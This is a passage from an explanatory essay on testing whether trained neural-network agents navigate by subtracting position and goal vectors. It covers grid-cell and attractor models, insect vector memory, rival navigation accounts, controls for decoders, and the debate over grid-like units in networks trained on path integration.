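If we move both the position and the goal forward by 1, the position becomes 8, with code (2, 0), and the goal becomes 3, with code (0, 3). The difference is still (1, 3). The difference stays the same for any shift s, because (g + s) − (x + s) = g − x.

Conversely, suppose that no common shift of the codes x and g ever changes the agent's choice of move, F(x, g). Shifting both codes by −x gives F(x, g) = F(0, g − x), so the choice depends only on the displacement g − x.

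A lookup table need not have this symmetry. The track has 144 pairs of position and goal, but only 12 displacements if we count those that differ by 12 steps as the same. If every entry in the table is "left" or "right", there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible tables, and only 2¹² of them have the symmetry. However, training pushes the entries towards the correct moves, which have the symmetry, so a well-trained table passes the test on every pair it has learned. The test is informative only for pairs that were not in the training data.

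An agent that ignores both codes also passes, since shifting them doesn't change what it does. Experimenters therefore also need to shift one code alone. In the example, if they change only the position code to (0, 0), the code for place 0, the difference becomes (2, 2), which decodes to 2 steps forward, so an agent that was heading back should turn round.

The shift has to happen inside the network, because moving the actual agent and goal would also change what the agent sees, and any change in its behaviour could be a response to the new view. The shift should be small enough to keep both places inside the arena and away from walls, where a good navigator has reason to deviate from the straight line.

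The test can also help show where the subtraction happens. Bush and colleagues compare a circuit that first decodes the two places separately with one that goes straight from phase differences to "vector cells", each standing for one displacement. In both circuits, shifting the two places by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. But the first circuit has an extra stage where the shift changes which cells are active, whereas the vector cells respond as before. The test can't distinguish one-step subtraction from look-ahead, because both depend only on the displacement. Timing, or recordings of the intermediate steps, would be more useful for that.

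### Circuits that could carry out the steps

Neuroscientists have designed circuits of simple units that can carry out most of the algorithm. These circuits show what an implementation could look like, although training might produce something quite different.

The standard design for path integration is the continuous attractor, a network with a continuous range of stable activity patterns. In *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009), each neuron on a sheet inhibits a ring of neurons around it, and the activity settles into evenly spaced bumps. If opposite edges of the sheet are connected, the bumps are equally stable wherever they are, so their location can serve as a memory of position.

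To update that memory, the network has to slide the bumps as the animal moves. Each neuron has a preferred direction (north, south, east or west), and its outgoing connections are centred two neurons away in that direction. Its activity sᵢ follows

τ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + f(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼsⱼ + 1 + α eᵢ·v),

where τ sets how fast the neuron responds, f replaces negative numbers with zero, Wᵢⱼ is the connection from neuron j, eᵢ is the preferred direction and α sets the influence of velocity. When the animal is still, the pushes in opposite directions cancel. When it runs east, the east-preferring neurons receive more input and the bumps slide east at a speed proportional to the animal's. The distance they slide is therefore the sum of its movements.

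A simulated network of 128 × 128 neurons followed a rat's recorded path for 20 minutes and about 260 m, with an error under 15 cm. Noise shortens the time a network can stay accurate. With randomly timed spikes, the bumps in a network of about that size drift by half a period in roughly 400 seconds.

The design also predicts the effects of interventions. After a random disturbance to a few neurons, the pattern should recover. Extra input to some of the direction-sensitive neurons should shift the whole pattern, moving every cell's firing by the same amount. If each cell tracked position separately, only the stimulated cells would change.

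A periodic code suits this kind of updating. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in *If grid cells are the answer, what is the question?* that the active cell in a grid module and the animal's next step together determine which cell should be active next, wherever the animal is. If cells instead fired at several irregular places, the circuit would have to learn the next pattern for every combination of active cells. Dorrell and Whittington also report that connections measured in the brain match the shifted wiring of the attractor model, which is strong evidence that animals use something like it.

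The attractor covers only the first step of the algorithm. A model of the insect brain by Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, covers the rest. It stores a home vector, which points from the insect to its nest, across 16 integrator cells with 8 preferred directions. Leaving aside a constant baseline, a cell with preferred direction αᵢ holds

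rᵢ = |h| cos(φ − αᵢ),

where |h| is the distance home and φ is the direction. Each cell thus holds the component of the home vector along its own direction, so subtracting two such patterns cell by cell subtracts the vectors.

When the insect finds food, a memory neuron copies the current pattern into the strengths of its inhibitory connections. When the insect later recalls that memory, the neuron subtracts the stored pattern from the current one, and the steering cells turn the insect in the resulting direction. At the nest the current home vector is zero, so the subtraction gives the reverse of the stored vector, which points to the food.

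The circuit needs no extra machinery to produce shortcuts. Suppose an insect is at feeder A and recalls feeder B. With the nest at the origin, its current home vector is −A and the stored one is −B, so the circuit computes −A − (−B) = B − A, the direct route from A to B. In simulations, the insect got from the nest back to a feeder in 775 of 827 trials, and from one feeder to another in 173 of 193, although a simulated smell guided it over the last few steps. Le Moël and colleagues predict that blocking the memory neuron would stop an insect from using the stored vector, and that activating the neuron would send the insect towards the stored place from anywhere.

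The memory neuron is hypothetical, but the behaviour has been observed in bees and ants. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that bumblebees keep several path-integration vectors in long-term memory at once. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) trained ants to visit two feeders through separate channels that hid the landscape. They then removed feeder A and let the ants into a new channel that connected the two sites. Forty of 60 ants made their first U-turn on the side of feeder B, while ants that knew only feeder A split 8 to 9 between the two sides.

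The ants' errors are better evidence than their success. The channels hid part of the sky, which distorts an ant's compass in a known way that depends on the time of day, so Voegeli and colleagues could predict when the ants would misjudge the distance between the feeders. The ants' searches peaked closer to the predicted wrong location than to the real one. We would expect this if the ants had combined two distorted vectors, but it would be hard to explain if they had recognised the place.

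### The rival accounts

In response-based navigation, the agent chooses each move directly from its current view:

move = R(view).

On this account, the agent computes neither its position nor its distance from the goal. Insect researchers describe such an animal as knowing where to go rather than where it is. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Robotics-Inspired Framework for Insect Navigation*, Lochner, Honerkamp and colleagues (2024) discuss a version in which the animal sorts views by whether it is facing left or right of its target, and turns accordingly. The account is a serious competitor even in open spaces, since Govoni and Romanczuk (2025) trained agents that reach a hidden goal this way in *Visuospatial navigation without distance, prediction, integration, or maps*.

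A second rival does use position and goal, but looks up the answer:

move = T(x, g).

The agent may store a value for each place instead of storing moves, and go wherever the value is highest. A place's value is the reward the agent expects from there on. *Reinforcement Learning Using a Continuous Time Actor-Critic Framework with Spiking Neurons* describes a simulated animal of this kind. Its position comes from place cells, which fire at particular places, and it learns both a map of values and a preferred direction at each place. If the values are for only one goal, the animal has to learn again when the goal moves. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* points out this weakness in several such models.

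Testing on pairs left out of training would expose a memorised table like the one for the grid of 100 squares, but a neural network rarely stores each entry separately. It may interpolate, giving sensible moves for new pairs that resemble those it was trained on. Testers should therefore leave out whole regions of the arena rather than scattered pairs.

The third rival is a graph of known routes. Its nodes are places, its edges are passages the agent has used, and the agent searches for a chain of edges that leads to the goal. Because the graph stores only connections, the agent can combine old routes in new ways but cannot plan a route across unexplored ground.

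The graph account becomes much harder to distinguish from the vector account if the graph's edges also have lengths and angles. For example, if the agent knows that B is 3 m north of A, and C is 4 m east of B, it can add the two and head straight from A to C. According to *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, such a labelled graph can become so accurate that asking people to point at unseen objects won't distinguish it from a map with coordinates.

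A maze that no consistent set of coordinates fits might help distinguish the vector account from one in which the navigator uses a graph of connections. *Metric information in cognitive maps* describes an experiment in which William Warren and colleagues built such a maze, a virtual hedge maze with two invisible "wormholes" that moved people to another part of the maze and rotated them by 90°. Someone relying on coordinates should find this maze harder to learn than an ordinary one, while a graph can represent it easily. Only one of the 50 participants noticed anything odd. Researchers could build a similar maze for an artificial agent.

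An agent could also navigate without working out a vector, by comparing the codes for its position and its goal and moving so that they become more alike. Bush and colleagues note that with place cells this works only within the width of the largest firing field, because beyond it the codes have nothing in common. Dasbehera, Dogra and Redman (2025), in *Distance by de-correlation*, show how grid cells could extend the range. Grid spacing varies slightly between cells in a module, so the module's activity doesn't repeat exactly after each period, as it would if the spacings were identical, and the similarity declines with distance. In their simulations, realistic variation allowed a module to encode distances of up to several metres. Similarity gives only the distance, though, so the agent would have to try small moves to find the direction.

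### What each account predicts

The table assumes an open arena and an agent that has already learned its task. "Graph" means a graph without lengths or angles.

| Test | Vector algorithm | Response-based | Table or value function | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel shortcut | Direct, even over unvisited ground | Only if the views on the way prompt the right moves | Unreliable for untrained pairs | Only new combinations of known passages |
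| Substituted goal code | Heads straight for the new goal | No effect, because there is no goal code | Correct for trained pairs only | Takes known routes to the new goal |
| Lesion | Losing the position code affects all goals; losing one stored goal affects only that goal | Losing position-related units does no harm; losing the view does | Losing some entries affects only those pairs | Losing a node removes the routes through it |
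| Larger arena | Works until the code wraps or errors build up | Depends on how the views change | No entries for new places | No routes until the agent explores |
| Common shift of both codes | Same move | Same move, and shifting one code has no effect either | May change for untrained pairs | May change, because the codes now stand for other nodes |

A periodic code makes the lesion prediction more specific. In the earlier example, silencing the module with period 4 leaves only the other module's difference of 1, which fits displacements of −5, −2, 1 and 4, so the agent might set off the wrong way. Burak and colleagues expect spare modules to compensate for some damage, but further damage to cause a sudden loss of accuracy at every scale. If each module instead handled distances of its own size, losing the module with the smallest period would affect only fine judgements.

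The larger arena is most useful when two accounts predict different destinations in it. Suppose the goal is 2 m from the west wall of a square room 8 m wide, and experimenters double its length and width. A vector agent that starts from a familiar corner should search 2 m from the wall. An agent guided only by the angles between corners should search 4 m from it, because those angles are the same at corresponding points in the two rooms. But Burak and Fiete note that grid patterns in animals stretch, at least for a while, when experimenters enlarge a familiar enclosure. A vector agent whose position code stretched in the same way would also search at 4 m, so researchers would need to check the code as well as the destination.

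The accounts can also be true of the same agent in different situations. Govoni and Romanczuk point out that animals learn map-based and response-based navigation in parallel, in proportions that vary between individuals. A trained network might likewise use a vector to cross the arena, then respond to familiar views near the goal. Silencing its position code would then disrupt long journeys but leave short ones intact, and an average over all journeys would hide the difference.

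## What behaviour and decoding can show

The two easiest ways to test these accounts are to watch where an agent goes and to train a decoder, a separate model that predicts a quantity such as position from the agent's activations. Neither changes anything inside the network. Both are much better at showing that an account is false than that it is true. Behaviour can rule out accounts that predict the wrong movements, and decoding can sometimes rule out accounts whose variables the network doesn't contain.

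### Three ways to reach a hidden goal

In *Fundamental Vision-Based Navigation Algorithms*, the first version of their 2025 paper, Govoni and Romanczuk (2024) used Marr's levels to design their experiment. They fixed the computational level by giving every agent the same task. They also fixed much of the implementation (the agents' senses, movements and architecture, but not their weights). The algorithm could vary, so they trained many agents from scratch and compared the strategies that emerged.

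The task resembles the Morris water maze, in which a rat has to find a platform hidden under cloudy water. An agent starts at a random place in a square arena, facing a random direction, and has to reach an invisible patch that never moves. It sees through eight rays spread over 144°. Each ray registers which wall it hits, but not how far away the wall is. The network is feedforward, so it has no memory. Its single output sets how sharply the agent turns, and the agent moves more slowly the sharper it turns. An evolutionary algorithm tested populations of slightly different networks and moved the weights towards those of the networks that reached the patch soonest.

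Most of these agents learned one of two strategies. "Indirect sequential" agents travel in long straight lines joined by sharp turns, often close to right angles. They may head at right angles to the patch, or away from it, before turning back towards it. The turns happen along roughly elliptical arcs between neighbouring corners of the arena.

The arcs come from the geometry of the agent's view. Any two rays are a fixed angle apart, and the points from which two corners appear that same angle apart form an arc joining the corners. For a stationary agent with rays 90° apart, the arc would be a semicircle with the wall as its diameter. When the agent crosses an arc with the right heading, two rays pass over two corners at once, and this change in the view triggers a turn. The agent can get the same view anywhere on the arc if its heading changes to match, so the view doesn't determine where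 on the arc the agent is, but the turn works from any of these positions.

Evidence beyond the look of the tracks supports this explanation. Govoni and Romanczuk moved a corner of the arena and changed the width of the agents' view, and the arcs stretched and shifted as expected from the geometry. A numerical search for places where two rays meet two corners also reproduced the arcs. The agents had also learned to adjust the arcs. An agent that turns faster on its approach meets the two corners at a different point, which can move an arc to a more useful place.

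"Biased diffusive" agents have no such turning points. They keep looping, but turn slowly when they face the patch and quickly when they face away. An agent that covers 3 units while facing the patch and 1 unit while facing away gets 2 units closer with each loop. Sperm cells approach an egg in a similar way, by varying the curvature of their path as the concentration of a chemical changes.

The third strategy, "direct pathing", appeared only when Govoni and Romanczuk made the rays register distance as well. Agents that used it usually turned towards the patch at once and went almost straight to it, although a few that started near a corner circled there indefinitely. As the researchers weakened the distance signal, direct pathing became rarer and finally disappeared. At an intermediate signal strength, all three strategies evolved.

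### Telling the strategies apart

To classify the agents, Govoni and Romanczuk used two measurements of their tracks. One is how long an agent keeps its initial heading. If φ(t) is the heading at time t, the correlation

C(t) = ⟨cos[φ(t₀ + t) − φ(t₀)]⟩,

averaged over runs, is 1 while the headings are unchanged and near 0 once they are unrelated to the initial ones. The decorrelation time is how long the headings take to pass a 50% threshold.

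The other measurement, directedness, concerns how many different headings an agent takes at a given place. The researchers divided headings into 16 directions and calculated the entropy H of their frequencies at each place. They then rescaled it:

D = (H_max − H) / (H_max − H_min).

With 16 directions, H_max is 4 bits and H_min is 0. If the agent always passes a place in the same direction, D is 1 there. If it uses two directions equally often, H is 1 bit and D is 0.75. If it uses all 16 equally often, D is 0. Looping agents scored low on both measurements, sequential agents scored in the middle, and direct agents scored high. Simulated random walkers could match any of the decorrelation times, but their directedness was far too low until the researchers added a pull towards the patch. The tracks therefore rule out undirected search as an account of the agents' behaviour.

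Performance alone would not have separated the two angle-only strategies. With eight rays, the sequential strategy evolved more often and did somewhat better, and with more rays the looping strategy gained the advantage, but average performance stayed about the same. The difference was clearer when Govoni and Romanczuk added a little noise to the visual angles. The sequential agents often lost their way, while the looping agents were hardly affected. This makes sense if the sequential agents rely on exact angles at particular moments and the looping agents sample the whole arena as they spin.

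Some agents fell between the groups, so the researchers partly chose where to draw the boundaries. The groups are also patterns of movement, not algorithms. The experiments with corners and noise support an account of the steps the sequential agents follow, but there is less evidence about the direct agents.

### What reaching the goal leaves open

An agent can evidently find a hidden goal from anywhere in an open space without computing its position or a vector to the goal. Someone who saw only the angle-only agents' success rate could easily have concluded that they used a map. The detours and loops in their tracks count against the vector account, which predicts a straight path.

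The direct agents take straight paths. Govoni and Romanczuk suggest that these agents use their distances from the walls to work out the patch's location and direction. They may be right, but straight paths aren't enough to show it. The patch never moves, so the displacement g − x depends only on the agent's position x. An agent that sees the distances to identifiable walls can generally get both its position and its heading from the view. A rule that maps the view directly to a turn can therefore produce the same movements as the vector algorithm throughout the arena.

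We can still rule out parts of the vector algorithm for these agents, because a network without memory can't add up its movements or store a newly found goal. But we know this from the architecture, and someone who had only the tracks, like a biologist watching an unfamiliar animal, couldn't rule out either ability.

Govoni and Romanczuk use their results to argue against assuming that animals have cognitive maps. Vision alone is enough for the task, and the agents' tracks resemble those of rodents in the water maze. Some rodents set off in a clearly wrong direction and then reach the platform with a single turn. Others spin as they approach it, which one group of researchers called "nonsense movements". A standard argument for maps is that animals take novel shortcuts, but Govoni and Romanczuk cite experiments by William Warren in which people made consistent errors when judging directions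 and combining routes.

This is a good argument against inferring a map from success, but a weaker one for concluding that rodents lack a map, because different mechanisms can produce similar tracks, as the direct agents illustrate. Govoni and Romanczuk don't claim that rodents lack a map. They allow that the distance signal they gave their agents might come from a map in a real animal.

The arena also limits the conclusion. It is a small square with four distinguishable walls, no obstacles and a single goal, and each agent evolved in it. It isn't obvious how a strategy that relies on the angles between the corners could reach a second goal or work in a building with many rooms. The experiment shows that this task doesn't require an agent to compute its position, but harder tasks may.

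### Behaviour that requires memory

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents in a much larger world called ForageWorld, a grid of 96 × 96 squares with lakes, predators and patches of food that temporarily run out. An agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it and has to keep itself fed, watered and rested. The layout is new in every episode, so the weights can't store where the food is. Each agent has a recurrent layer of 512 units and no built-in map.

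The trained agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, much as ants and bees do in unfamiliar surroundings. Later they returned by direct routes to patches they had found. In 7,978 choices by five agents, they favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more food, and tended to avoid those where they had met predators. Agents without a recurrent layer often got stuck in small loops and died sooner.

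This behaviour rules out more than the behaviour in the small arena does. When a patch is out of sight and its location is new, the current view alone is rarely enough to guide an agent back to it, so a purely response-based account is implausible. But an agent could return to a patch by subtracting vectors, searching a graph of places or following remembered landmarks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could not log the exact locations of all the trees, rocks and lakes, which limited how well they could study landmark use.

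They also trained decoders on the recurrent layer. A linear decoder recovered an agent's position relative to its starting point, and did better than chance even for positions 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. They took this as evidence of memory and planning.

However, during training they had also rewarded accurate estimates of position. The network had an extra output for its position relative to the start, and its loss included the squared error of that output,

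L_aux = E[‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖²],

where pₜ is the true position at time t and p̂ₜ the network's estimate. When the researchers left this term out, decoding fell to chance. The agents' movements looked much the same without it, although their performance declined in large arenas. So the position code was there because the designers asked for it. The decline suggests that the code, or the training that produced it, helps over long distances, while the similar movements suggest that much of the foraging doesn't depend on a position that a linear decoder can find.

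Decoding a future position is also weak evidence of planning. Anyone who knows the present position and heading of an agent walking steadily north can predict that it will probably be further north in 20 steps. To show that the network contains a plan, the decoder would have to be more accurate than a prediction from the agent's true position and recent movements. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead compared the decoder with a baseline calculated from the agents' average displacement.

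### Position in an agent that navigates by pictures

A successful decoder can give a misleading impression of how a network organises its activity, as an older case shows. In 2017, Yuke Zhu and colleagues trained an agent, without giving it coordinates, to move through realistic virtual rooms until its camera view matched a target picture. The network processed the current view and the target with the same image-recognition layers, combined the results into a list of 512 numbers, and used that list to choose a move.

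In *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, Muryy, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020) trained a multilayer decoder on these lists of activity, and it could recover the camera's position. They then compared how far apart two places were with how different their lists were. If the activity were laid out like a map, places far apart in the room would have very different lists. In a virtual bathroom, the correlation was only 0.09, but it rose to 0.67 when they compared only lists with the same target and the same camera direction.

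A two-dimensional plot of the lists showed why. The lists clustered by target, and within each cluster they separated by camera direction. Position appeared only as a gradual change along strips of lists that shared a direction. Two lists from the same spot could therefore be far apart if the agent had different targets.

The correlation doesn't show that the network lacks a separate variable for position. A network could have one unit that holds the position along a corridor, from 0 to 5, and another that holds 100 for one target and 200 for the other. The target would account for nearly all the distance between activity patterns, even though position had its own unit. A better test would be to train the decoder on four of the agent's five targets and try it on the fifth. If it still worked, the position code would be independent of the target, as the vector account requires.

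Muryy and colleagues tested whether the code supports simple geometry. They averaged the lists for two places and decoded the result, which should give the midpoint if position varies along straight lines in the space of activity. For comparison, they built a code by hand from the angles between visible points. Errors grew steadily with the distance between the two places for the hand-built code, as one would expect of a geometric code, but not for the learned code. The inputs to the two codes were too different to compare the size of their errors fairly, but the result counts against a simple map-like layout.

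### Routes as well as places

Activity at the same place can also differ between visits because the agent is heading to a different destination. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained recurrent agents in an arena with a long wall and a corridor behind it that led to the goal. An agent could go round the end of the wall or, in some episodes, take a shortcut through a gap in the middle. A pink panel filled the gap when the shortcut was closed.

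Liu and Borisyuk recorded the 64 units of the recurrent layer before the agent entered the corridor, and sorted the recordings by the route it then took. The agent's positions in the two groups overlapped considerably, but the activity patterns grew more distinct as training continued, and were also more distinct in agents that used the shortcut more. Individual units also carried information about location, which appeared early in training and levelled off while the agents were still learning to use the shortcut. Liu and Borisyuk concluded that the layer as a whole encodes the planned route as well as the present location.

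Better agents take the shortcut when it is open and the long way when it is closed, so the pink panel is visible in one group and absent in the other. The activity might differ only because the view does. To control for this, Liu and Borisyuk ran every network through one agent's recorded actions with the shortcut open, so that all the networks received the same views. The activity patterns still separated more in networks with more training.

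This control shows that the separation didn't grow only because the agents' behaviour had changed what they saw, but it doesn't establish that the activity encodes a plan. An agent going to the shortcut tends to face a different way from one going to the end of the wall, and has seen different things on the way. A recurrent layer that recorded only heading and recent views could therefore also separate the two groups. The networks also weren't choosing the route in the replayed runs. One could test the planning account by comparing moments with the same position, heading and recent views but different later choices, or by changing the activity to see whether the agent switches routes.

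### Why a decoder can succeed too easily

A decoder may itself compute the result it outputs. In the circuit that computes whether two inputs match, suppose we train a decoder on a layer that only holds the inputs, A₁ and A₂, each 0 or 1. A decoder with a hidden layer can learn to output whether they match, although nothing in that layer has compared them. A linear decoder can't, because it only adds up weighted activations and a constant. When the decoder with a hidden layer succeeds and the linear one fails, the comparison may well have happened in the decoder.

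A linear decoder can give misleading support to the vector account, because the crucial step in that account, subtracting position from goal, is itself linear. Suppose the agent with the memorised table holds the coordinates of its position and goal in separate units. A linear decoder can recover the displacement g − x perfectly by giving the goal units a weight of +1 and the position units a weight of −1, although the agent only looks up its moves. Decoding displacement from a layer that also contains position and goal is therefore hardly any evidence that the agent performs the subtraction.

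A decoder can also memorise its training data. A linear decoder that predicts two coordinates from 512 units has 1,026 parameters, 513 for each coordinate. With recordings from 500 places, it could usually fit any coordinates, even randomly shuffled ones. This resembles Putnam's trick of labelling the states of a rock after the event. The remedy is to test the decoder on places that weren't used to fit it, because made-up labels fail on cases the labeller hasn't seen.

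Even a sound decoder may only recover information that was already in the input. In a feedforward network, each layer's activity depends entirely on the current input, so it can't contain more information about an agent's position than the agent's view does. If the view determines the position, the activity will often determine it too, whatever the network is for. In Govoni and Romanczuk's sequential agents, for example, the wall that each ray hits narrows down the agent's position, so a decoder would probably recover something about position from the activations, even though the agents' turning rule doesn't use position.

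In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) used a moving camera to capture 24 views from each of 289 places in a virtual laboratory, and fed the images to networks designed to recognise objects. Linear decoders trained on 30% of the places predicted position, heading and distance to the nearest wall at other places far better than chance. This was also true when the networks were untrained, with random weights.

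eLife's published reviews of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* contain reasonable objections. One reviewer suspected that the patterns on the walls of the box were so distinctive that simple visual filters could reveal the camera's position. Another found it unsurprising that many weakly informative units together reveal position, and added that it is not enough to show that a baseline exists; one must also measure whether the system of interest does better. Luo and colleagues replied that they had meant their networks as a baseline, not as a model of the brain, and planned to vary the room. The objections count against their broader claims about the brain, but both also support comparing a trained network with an untrained one in the same environment when decoding from it.

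### Controls for a decoder

Each of these problems has a control.

| Possible problem | Control | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not create the code | Decode from the same architecture with random weights | The untrained network does about as well |
| The input already carries the quantity | Decode from the raw input | The input does about as well |
| The decoder does the computing | Use a simpler decoder | Accuracy collapses |
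| The decoder has memorised the recordings | Test on places left out of its training | Errors near chance at the new places |

For a recurrent network, the raw input has to include past views and movements, because the network could have stored any of them. The places left out of the decoder's training should form whole regions, as in the test for a memorised table, because decoders can interpolate too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained their decoders on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest, which prevents the decoders from exploiting the similarity between adjacent moments. But an agent that keeps returning to the same patches will cross much of the same ground in both parts of the episode.

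The size of the difference also matters. Suppose position errors are 5% of the arena's width for a trained network, 6% for an untrained one and 30% for guessing. A report that compared the trained network only with guessing would be accurate but misleading, because training made hardly any difference.

A failed control weakens the argument from decoding, but it doesn't refute the account. A trained network might well use position information that an untrained network also contains. Passing all four controls doesn't show that the network uses the information either, because what the decoder reads may have no effect on later layers. DeepMind's researchers decoded from their maze agent and also changed its codes.

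The hardest choice is how simple the decoder should be, because one that is too simple can miss a real code. If the two modules for the 12-place track, with periods 3 and 4, each have one unit per remainder, their code identifies every place exactly. A linear decoder adds a contribution from the active unit in each module. If it is right at places 0, 4 and 9, whose codes are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), it has to output 4 + 9 − 0 = 13 for the code (1, 1), which is the code for place 1. So a linear decoder would fail on a network with a perfect periodic code for position, and someone who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent position. A decoder that first combines the two modules would succeed, but it would be doing part of the computation that the network itself does according to the vector account.

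## Grid-like units in trained networks and whether they do the work

A decoder combines many units, but researchers can also study units one at a time, as neuroscientists do with single cells. They run a trained network along simulated paths through an arena, average each unit's activity at each location, and plot the averages as a rate map. In some networks trained on path integration, many rate maps show patches of activity arranged in a lattice, much as in the rate maps of grid cells.

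These grid-like units have led to two claims: that learning to path-integrate produces them, and that they carry out the path integration. Each claim needs its own evidence, because training might produce grid-like units that the network barely uses, and units that do all of a network's path integration might appear only under settings its designers happened to choose.

### Networks that learned grid-like units

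Cueva and Wei (2018) reported an early case of grid-like units in trained networks in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks to Perform Spatial Localization*. Their networks had 100 recurrent units, received the speed and direction of a simulated animal, and had to output its x and y coordinates. Cueva and Wei added noise to the units and penalised high activity to represent the energy that neurons use. After training, some units were active when the animal was at the points of a lattice. Others were active in parallel bands, along a wall, or in irregular patches. The lattices tended to be rectangular in a square arena and came closer to the hexagonal pattern of biological grid cells in triangular and hexagonal arenas.

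To compare units with grid cells, researchers use a grid score. A hexagonal lattice looks the same after a turn of 60° or 120°, but not after a turn of 30°, 90° or 150°. The researchers correlate the rate map with shifted copies of itself, which produces a second map, and then correlate that second map with rotated copies of itself. If r₆₀ is the correlation after a turn of 60°, and so on, a common version of the score is

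min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀).

If a unit's correlations are 0.8 and 0.7 at 60° and 120°, and −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4 at the other angles, its score is 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9. A perfect square lattice can't score above zero, because it correlates perfectly with itself after a 90° rotation.

Banino, Barry and colleagues at DeepMind found hexagonal patterns in a larger network, described in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), and later built a goal-seeking agent on top of it. A recurrent layer received velocity signals and passed its activity to a layer of 512 linear units. The network had to use these units to produce the activity of simulated place cells and of head-direction cells, which respond to the direction an animal is facing. During training, dropout silenced a random half of the linear units at each step. After 15 seconds of movement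 in an arena 2.2 m wide, the trained network's position error averaged 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

Of the 512 linear units, 129 had grid scores higher than expected from shuffled rate maps. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, so each cluster was about 1.5 times the one before, as in rodents. When Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times, 23% of the units were grid-like on average, with little variation. They concluded that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". But no grid-like units appeared when they trained on the same task without regularisation (techniques such as dropout that restrain a network during training), so the task can't have been enough on its own.

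The choice of baseline also matters. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) compared the units of Banino and colleagues with random noise blurred until only broad bumps remained, and found that the units scored no higher than the noise. Blurred noise has bumps of similar size at similar distances, so some of it looks roughly hexagonal by chance.

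### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete measured how often training networks on path integration produces grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the function each unit applies to its input, the training method, and how the network had to report its position. A network passed if its average error was below 10 cm, and it counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, and about 10% of those had grid-like activity.

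The 10% is a share of the settings the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate of how likely grid-like units are in networks generally. If anything, it is too high for that, because Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those known to produce grids. The outcome also depended on the readout target, the form in which the network reports position, and this result is more informative than the percentage.

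| Readout target | Hexagonal grid-like units |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | None |
| Distance and angle | None |
| Place-like units, each with one smooth bump of activity | None |
| Place-like units whose bump has a ring of suppressed activity around it, all of one well-chosen width | In many networks |
| The same, but with mixed widths and several bumps per unit | None |

Most networks learned to path-integrate regardless of the target they were trained on. The target that produced grids is a poor match for real place cells, whose firing fields have no ring of suppression and vary in width, and which often respond at several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the target more realistic by mixing bump widths and adding extra bumps, the networks stayed as accurate but the grids disappeared. The width of the bump also set the spacing of the grid. Almost every network had only one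 spacing, whereas an animal has several modules of grid cells with different spacings.

### Why the target matters

Sorscher and colleagues had already published a theory of this dependence in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). The network computes its output from weighted sums of its hidden units' activity. If training penalizes activity, the best patterns for the hidden units are those that account for most of the variation in the target. When the place-like units are copies of one bump shifted to different places, these patterns are waves across the arena, and the problem reduces to finding which wavelengths are strongest in the target.

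Suppose the target is a narrow bump of width σ₁ minus a broad bump of width σ₂, each scaled to have the same total. In an idealised arena without walls, the strength of waves with frequency k is proportional to

(e^(−σ₁²k²/2) − e^(−σ₂²k²/2))².

This is zero at k = 0, rises to a peak and falls again. With widths of 12 and 24 cm, the peak is at a wavelength of about 78 cm. Doubling both widths doubles the wavelength, so the designers' choice of widths sets the spacing of the grid. A single bump has no second term, so the strength is greatest at k = 0 and no particular spacing stands out.

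The peak fixes a wavelength but not a direction, so the waves could combine into squares, hexagons or an irregular pattern. Hexagons have an advantage when activity can't be negative, because a smaller constant has to be added to make the pattern non-negative. Three equal waves at 60° to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice that ranges from −1.5 to 3, so the constant is 1.5. For two such waves at right angles, which form a square lattice ranging from −2 to 2, it is 2. Dorrell and Whittington mention an explanation of this kind alongside a more technical one from Sorscher and colleagues.

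Sorscher and colleagues (2023) tested the theory on three architectures. With broad bumps, all three learned square grids. With a ring of suppression, they learned irregular patterns, which became hexagonal when the researchers also required non-negative activity or connections. One of the three, a feedforward network that received place-cell activity and never integrated a velocity, learned the same patterns. This is good evidence for the theory, but also evidence that path integration wasn't needed to produce the patterns.

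### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) answered the criticism in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that hexagonal units had appeared in exactly those of the 11,000 networks where their theory predicted them.

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied that this concedes their main point, because a theory about waves in the target is not a theory about path integration. They also denied that meeting the theory's conditions is enough to produce grids. They had trained 1,086 networks on targets made by subtracting one Gaussian bump from another, all inside the range where the theory allows grids. Only one matched the grid scores of the well-chosen target in the table, and two networks that differed from it only in their random starting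 weights did not. Even with the well-chosen target, grids appeared at some widths between 8 and 20 cm and not at others. Sorscher and colleagues had reported stable results over a narrower range, 11 to 13 cm.

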